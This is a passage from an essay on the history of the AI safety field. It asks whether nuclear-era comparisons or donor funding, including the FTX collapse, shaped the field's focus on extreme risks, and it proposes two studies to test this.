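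The worry about extreme risks may have come before the comparisons. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear that machines could dominate people to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and Bostrom founded FHI thirteen years before Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe also wrote for readers who already prioritized extreme risks. If so, the field would have studied extinction and great-power conflict anyway, and nuclear history was just the most familiar way to discuss them.

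A training course could test fairly cheaply whether reading about nuclear regimes draws students towards research on extreme risks. The organisers would randomly assign half the students to read nuclear cases and the other half to read cases from product safety and labour law, then ask everyone to propose a research project. Judges who did not know which cases each student had read would sort the proposals by topic. If the nuclear cases raised the share of students choosing extreme risks from 30% to 45%, a trial with about 160 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers should also check what the students are working on a year later, because the readings may influence the assignment but have no effect on their careers.

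Researchers could use the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to study donors' influence on the field. Between February and August 2022, FTX's charitable fund gave $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. The company went bankrupt that November, the money stopped, and some recipients had to return their grants. Researchers could compare how the recipients' work changed after the collapse with how it changed at similar groups that had other funders. If the groups that lost money moved to different topics but kept using nuclear comparisons, this would suggest that donors' priorities influence research topics more than the comparisons do. The result would be less clear if other donors with the same priorities had quickly replaced the money.
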